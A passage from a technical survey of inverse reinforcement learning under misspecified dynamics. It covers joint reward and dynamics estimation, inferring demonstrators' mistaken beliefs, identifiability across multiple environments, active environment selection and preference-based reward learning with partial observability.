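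Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other kinds of data. They also call for algorithms designed to withstand misspecification, citing the robust method of Viano and colleagues as an example. But that method's guarantees bound the return lost in imitation, not the error in the inferred reward.

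## Estimating the dynamics along with the reward

The methods so far try to limit the harm from a wrong transition model without correcting it. A learner can also try to correct the model from people's behaviour, because their choices depend on what they expect their actions to do. Someone who avoids a stone may think it is slippery or may just dislike stones, so the learner has to decide how much of the behaviour to attribute to the reward and how much to the dynamics.

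### What choices reveal about the dynamics

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, fit the reward and the dynamics together. As in ordinary maximum likelihood, they maximise the log-probability of the demonstrations, which is the sum of all the terms log π(aₜ | sₜ) and log T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ). But T is now unknown, as are the reward weights and T_B, the transition model that the demonstrator believes. The reward weights and T_B both affect the policy π. Changing a probability in T_B changes the soft action values, and therefore the probability of the observed choices, so those choices can provide information about transitions that the data rarely contain.

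If a walker uses a stone 20% of the time when its slip probability is 0.05, the implied weight on falling in is −27.7. Suppose the same walker uses a stone at a second stream only 2% of the time. In 100 crossings the learner sees about two uses of that stone, far too few to estimate its slip probability directly. But with a weight of −27.7, using it 2% of the time implies a slip probability of 0.14. This is an estimate of what the walker believes, which differs from the true probability if they have misjudged the stone.

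Herman and colleagues keep T and T_B separate in theory but set them equal in their experiment. They simulated an agent crossing a map made from a satellite image. Moves succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest, and the learner estimated 45 transition parameters from the demonstrations. The joint method predicted new demonstrations better than two methods that estimated the dynamics first. This advantage was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations, or more than 12 when the researchers applied the learned reward and dynamics model to another map. The simulated agent knew the true dynamics and followed the softmax rule exactly, which is the most favourable case for this method.

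### Inferring a mistaken belief

Reddy and colleagues allow the demonstrator to be wrong. They first watch people perform tasks whose rewards Rᵢ are known, and look for the beliefs that best explain their actions:

minimise −Σ log πᵢ(a | s) over all tasks i and observed actions,

subject to Qᵢ(s, a) = Σ T_B(s′ | s, a) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)], where the sum runs over next states s′

This problem does not use the next states that actually occurred, because the person may have expected something else. If there are enough tasks, the known rewards identify the person's beliefs. With only one target, the method can explain almost any action by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight to the target. Several targets rule this out, because one set of beliefs has to explain the behaviour on all of them.

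In one simulation, a user who believed that an object had no inertia steered it towards 49 different targets. The method recovered this belief from 1,000 demonstrations per target. In another simulation, on a 7 × 7 grid, the user had mixed up the four direction keys. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning failed to find a useful reward under the assumption that the user knew what the keys really did, but succeeded with the inferred beliefs. A version of Herman and colleagues' joint method that was given no tasks with known rewards did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach.

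Reddy and colleagues also asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander with nine landing sites. The players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Nobody could check this against the players' beliefs, so the researchers tested whether using it to assist them helped. For each key press, a program worked out where the player expected to go and took the real action that came closest. With this assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. However, the assisted lander also moved 30% more slowly, which could make landing easier whatever a player believed.

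### An odd goal or an odd belief

When the rewards are unknown, it can be impossible to separate a person's beliefs from their goals. Suppose a person in a corridor has one button that moves them left and another that moves them right, and they press the left button 73% of the time. At a temperature of 1, this fits someone who values the left end at 1 more than the right end and knows how the buttons work. It equally fits someone who values the right end at 1 more than the left end and thinks the buttons are reversed, and observing more button presses would not show which explanation is correct.

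Reddy and colleagues suggest restricting beliefs so that people expect only outcomes that some real action could produce. This rules out a belief in teleporting to the target but still allows a belief that the buttons are reversed. We could settle the question by asking the person to go to the left end and seeing which button they press.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem extends to any kind of irrationality. They describe a person as a reward plus a planning algorithm, which turns the reward into behaviour. They first show that behaviour does not determine a unique pair. For example, a planner that perfectly maximises a reward acts exactly like one that perfectly minimises the opposite reward. Observing the person in more environments does not resolve this, since both pairs can still produce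 the same behaviour in each one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that the natural response, a preference for simpler explanations, cannot distinguish the true pair from others that lead to high regret, even when that preference is a reasonable one. A true account of a person may have to include many biases, while "this person wants exactly what they do" is short and fits their behavior perfectly.

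Solving this problem requires what they call normative assumptions, which can't be derived from observation alone. All the methods in this section make some. Herman and colleagues assume in their experiment that the demonstrator knows the dynamics. Reddy and colleagues assume that people pursue the goal they were given on the training tasks. Both also assume the softmax rule. Such assumptions can be reasonable, since someone asked to land between two flags is presumably trying to do so, but the demonstrations can't confirm them.

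### Assuming that the demonstrator is mostly right

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the demonstrator's accuracy an adjustable assumption. They choose the reward and the believed dynamics that maximise the average over the data of

log π(a | s) + λ log T_B(s′ | s, a)

The second term comes from a prior that favours beliefs consistent with the observed transitions. A large λ amounts to assuming that the demonstrator's model of the world is accurate, and at λ = 0 the estimate depends only on the demonstrator's choices. Wei and colleagues liken Herman and colleagues' method to a very small λ. That fits the version with separate believed and real dynamics, but when the two are equal, as in Herman and colleagues' experiment, the likelihood is exactly the λ = 1 case.

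If λ is too small, the learner can mistake false optimism for a high reward, or the reverse. Wei and colleagues showed this on a 5 × 5 grid with 100 demonstrations of an agent heading for one corner. They represented the reward as a probability distribution over squares, which should put all its probability on that corner. With λ = 0.001, the corner got 0.21, and the estimated dynamics included impossible diagonal moves that mostly pointed towards the goal. With λ = 0.5 and λ = 10, the corner got 0.43 and 0.41, and the estimated dynamics included fewer impossible moves. Estimating the dynamics first and then the reward gave the corner 0.36.

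A large λ also makes the learner cautious. The estimated dynamics must match the data where there are data. Elsewhere, the likelihood is higher under dynamics that make the alternatives worse, because these make the demonstrator's choices more probable. If a walker always takes the bridge and nobody has tried the stone, the best explanation is that the stone is very slippery, so the learner will avoid it too. Wei and colleagues show that this amounts to planning for the worst case outside the data, without having to specify an uncertainty set. The caution is not always justified, since the stone may be safe and the walker may never have noticed it.

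They also bound the difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's returns, including entropy, by

ε_π/(1 − γ) + γ(C + 1)R_max √(2ε_T)/(1 − γ)²

Here ε_π is the average negative log-probability that the learner's policy gives to the demonstrator's actions. The dynamics error ε_T is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the estimated dynamics from the true ones, averaged over the states and actions the demonstrator visits. C bounds the ratio between the two agents' visit frequencies, and R_max is the largest absolute reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions.

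With C = 1, keeping the second term below 10% of R_max/(1 − γ) requires ε_T to be below 0.000015 at γ = 0.9 and below 0.00000013 at γ = 0.99. Estimating the dynamics gives the learner a smaller error to start from but does not remove the sensitivity to the horizon. The first term does not vanish even when the learner perfectly copies a demonstrator who acts randomly. If the demonstrator tosses a fair coin at every step, ε_π is 0.69 and the bound at γ = 0.99 is at least 69, although the true difference is 0.

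Given ten expert demonstrations, the two versions of the method outperformed earlier methods in six of nine cases, covering three simulated robots with three datasets each. They did clearly worse in one case, where the data covered little of the expert's behaviour, and Wei and colleagues think the method was probably too conservative there. The experiments measured how well the learned policies performed but did not test whether the method can recover a false belief. Wei and colleagues leave biased human demonstrators to future work.

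### Watching the same person in several environments

Another approach changes the environment in which the demonstrator acts, which can distinguish rewards that produce the same behavior under the original dynamics. The walker who uses the stone 20% of the time might put a weight of −27.7 on falling in, or might dislike the stone itself by 1.39 and not mind the water. If the stone dries out and its slip probability drops to 0.01, a walker with the first reward will use it 43% of the time, while a walker with the second will still use it 20% of the time.

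The soft recursion shows how far this goes. Rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the observed policy:

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), where the sum runs over next states s′

In a single environment, any choice of V(s) gives a reward that explains the behaviour. With two environments, both formulas must give the same reward, which gives one equation for every state and action. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is 100 equations for 40 unknown values.

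The equations must still differ enough from one another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) defines a condition on pairs of environments under which either no reward fits both policies or the reward is unique up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that the reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix of the equations has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. This is the highest possible rank, because adding a constant to every reward never changes behaviour. The paper also gives conditions for three environments and for two demonstrators who differ only in how much they discount the future.

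This also helps with the rewards of 100 and −100 that cancel in a 50–50 gamble. Suppose the gamble leads to outcome A with probability p₁ in one environment and p₂ in another, and to B otherwise. If the demonstrator's choices show that it is worth q₁ and q₂, the reward for A minus the reward for B has to be

(q₂ − q₁)/(p₂ − p₁)

Suppose the true probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, and the learner takes the second to be 0.61. The inferred difference is then 9% too small. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.51 and the learner takes the second to be 0.52, the inferred difference is half what it should be. In this example, a small model error causes a small relative error in the reward as long as the environments differ by much more than the model error.

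The demonstrator must also know that the environment has changed. A walker who hasn't noticed that the stone is dry will keep using it 20% of the time, and the learner will wrongly conclude that the walker dislikes the stone itself.

### Choosing the next environment

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, so it matters which environments they come from. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin and colleagues let the learner choose environments from a fixed set. For each environment, they compute how much the demonstrator's policy would change if the reward weights shifted in each direction. When the policy would change a lot, few demonstrations are needed to estimate the reward in that direction.

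The method first uses each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then always picks the environment that adds the most information in directions where it has little. Once the learner has watched many crossings on a wet stone, another equally wet stone adds almost no information, while a dry one lets the learner distinguish a fear of falling from a dislike of stones.

The guarantee covers the worst shortfall in any environment in the set, when an agent plans there with the inferred reward. After n rounds with m demonstrations each, this shortfall is, with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors, at most a constant times

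d* d_U/(nm)

Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the set of environments can reveal, and d* measures how noisy the demonstrations are relative to the information they carry. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound. Cycling through the environments throughout gives a similar bound, with the number of environments in place of d_U. If behaviour in an environment outside the set depends on reward directions that the set never reveals, there can be an additional error that no amount of data removes.

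The guarantee starts only after the first phase, which can be extremely long. For 100-step demonstrations and the temperature in the paper's experiments, the stated condition requires more than ten million demonstrations, even if there is only one direction to learn. Villin and colleagues call the condition conservative. Their experiments used 100 demonstrations and set the length of the first phase by hand, so the theorem does not cover the results.

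They tested the method on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 training environments. The table gives the worst shortfall over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations.

| How the learner picks environments | Training environments all about equally different | Training environments unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Each in turn first, then active choice | 0.029 | 0.136 |
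| Earlier method for designing environments | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each in turn throughout | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One fixed environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |

Most of the gain in the first column comes from using more than one environment. Active choice matters more when only some of the environments are nearly redundant. In a second test with 100 mazes, active choice from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes that had no solution. In these mazes every goal was blocked, so the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that the reachable squares were all worth the same.

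Villin and colleagues also consider a misspecified demonstrator, whose behaviour in every environment fits a reward slightly different from the true one. The bound on the shortfall then gains a term proportional to the demonstrator's own shortfall, which more data can't reduce. The result covers a wrong temperature only if the error is very small. In the setting of the experiments, with reward weights of length 1, the temperature would have to be correct to within about 0.0005%. The result covers false beliefs about the dynamics only if a single reward close to the true one explains the resulting behaviour in every environment. All the simulated demonstrators followed the softmax rule in environments that the learner knew exactly, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with a wrong transition model.

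### Other ways to learn the missing part

*Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Xiangli Chen and Brian Ziebart, 2013) estimates the dynamics by maximum causal entropy. It treats the policy as known and looks for the most random dynamics that match observed statistics. The solution is again a softmax recursion, but over next observations instead of actions. It minimises the worst-case logarithmic penalty for predicting the system's behaviour under that policy.

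A forecaster who knows nothing about the stone would put the probability of a slip at 0.5, and one who has to match a 5% slip rate would put it at 0.05. The estimate is cautious about prediction but not about reward, because it does not depend on how bad a fall is. It does depend on the policy that will drive the system, so a planner that changes its policy may need a new estimate. The method can reweight data from other policies, but this fails for actions that those policies never take. Chen and Ziebart report no experiments.

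Asking people to compare outcomes avoids some of these problems. If a person says which of two completed journeys they prefer, and the learner observes everything that happened in both, fitting the reward does not require a transition model. Asking someone to compare outcomes A and B would distinguish rewards of 100 and −100 from rewards of 0 and 0.

A model becomes necessary again when part of the state is hidden. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that uses an estimated model to infer the hidden states and then fits a reward to people's comparisons. Their bound on the reward error has a sampling term that shrinks with more comparisons, a term caused by the wrong model that does not, and a bias from the regularisation that keeps the estimate stable.

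To stop errors in the inferred states from building up over time, they assume that

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

where κ_P is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between the observations that two states produce. This resembles the earlier result that model errors stop accumulating when the world quickly forgets what the agent did, but the requirement is strict. If some pair of states never produces the same observation, κ_Φ is 0, and the next-state distributions from any two states have to overlap by more than 75%.
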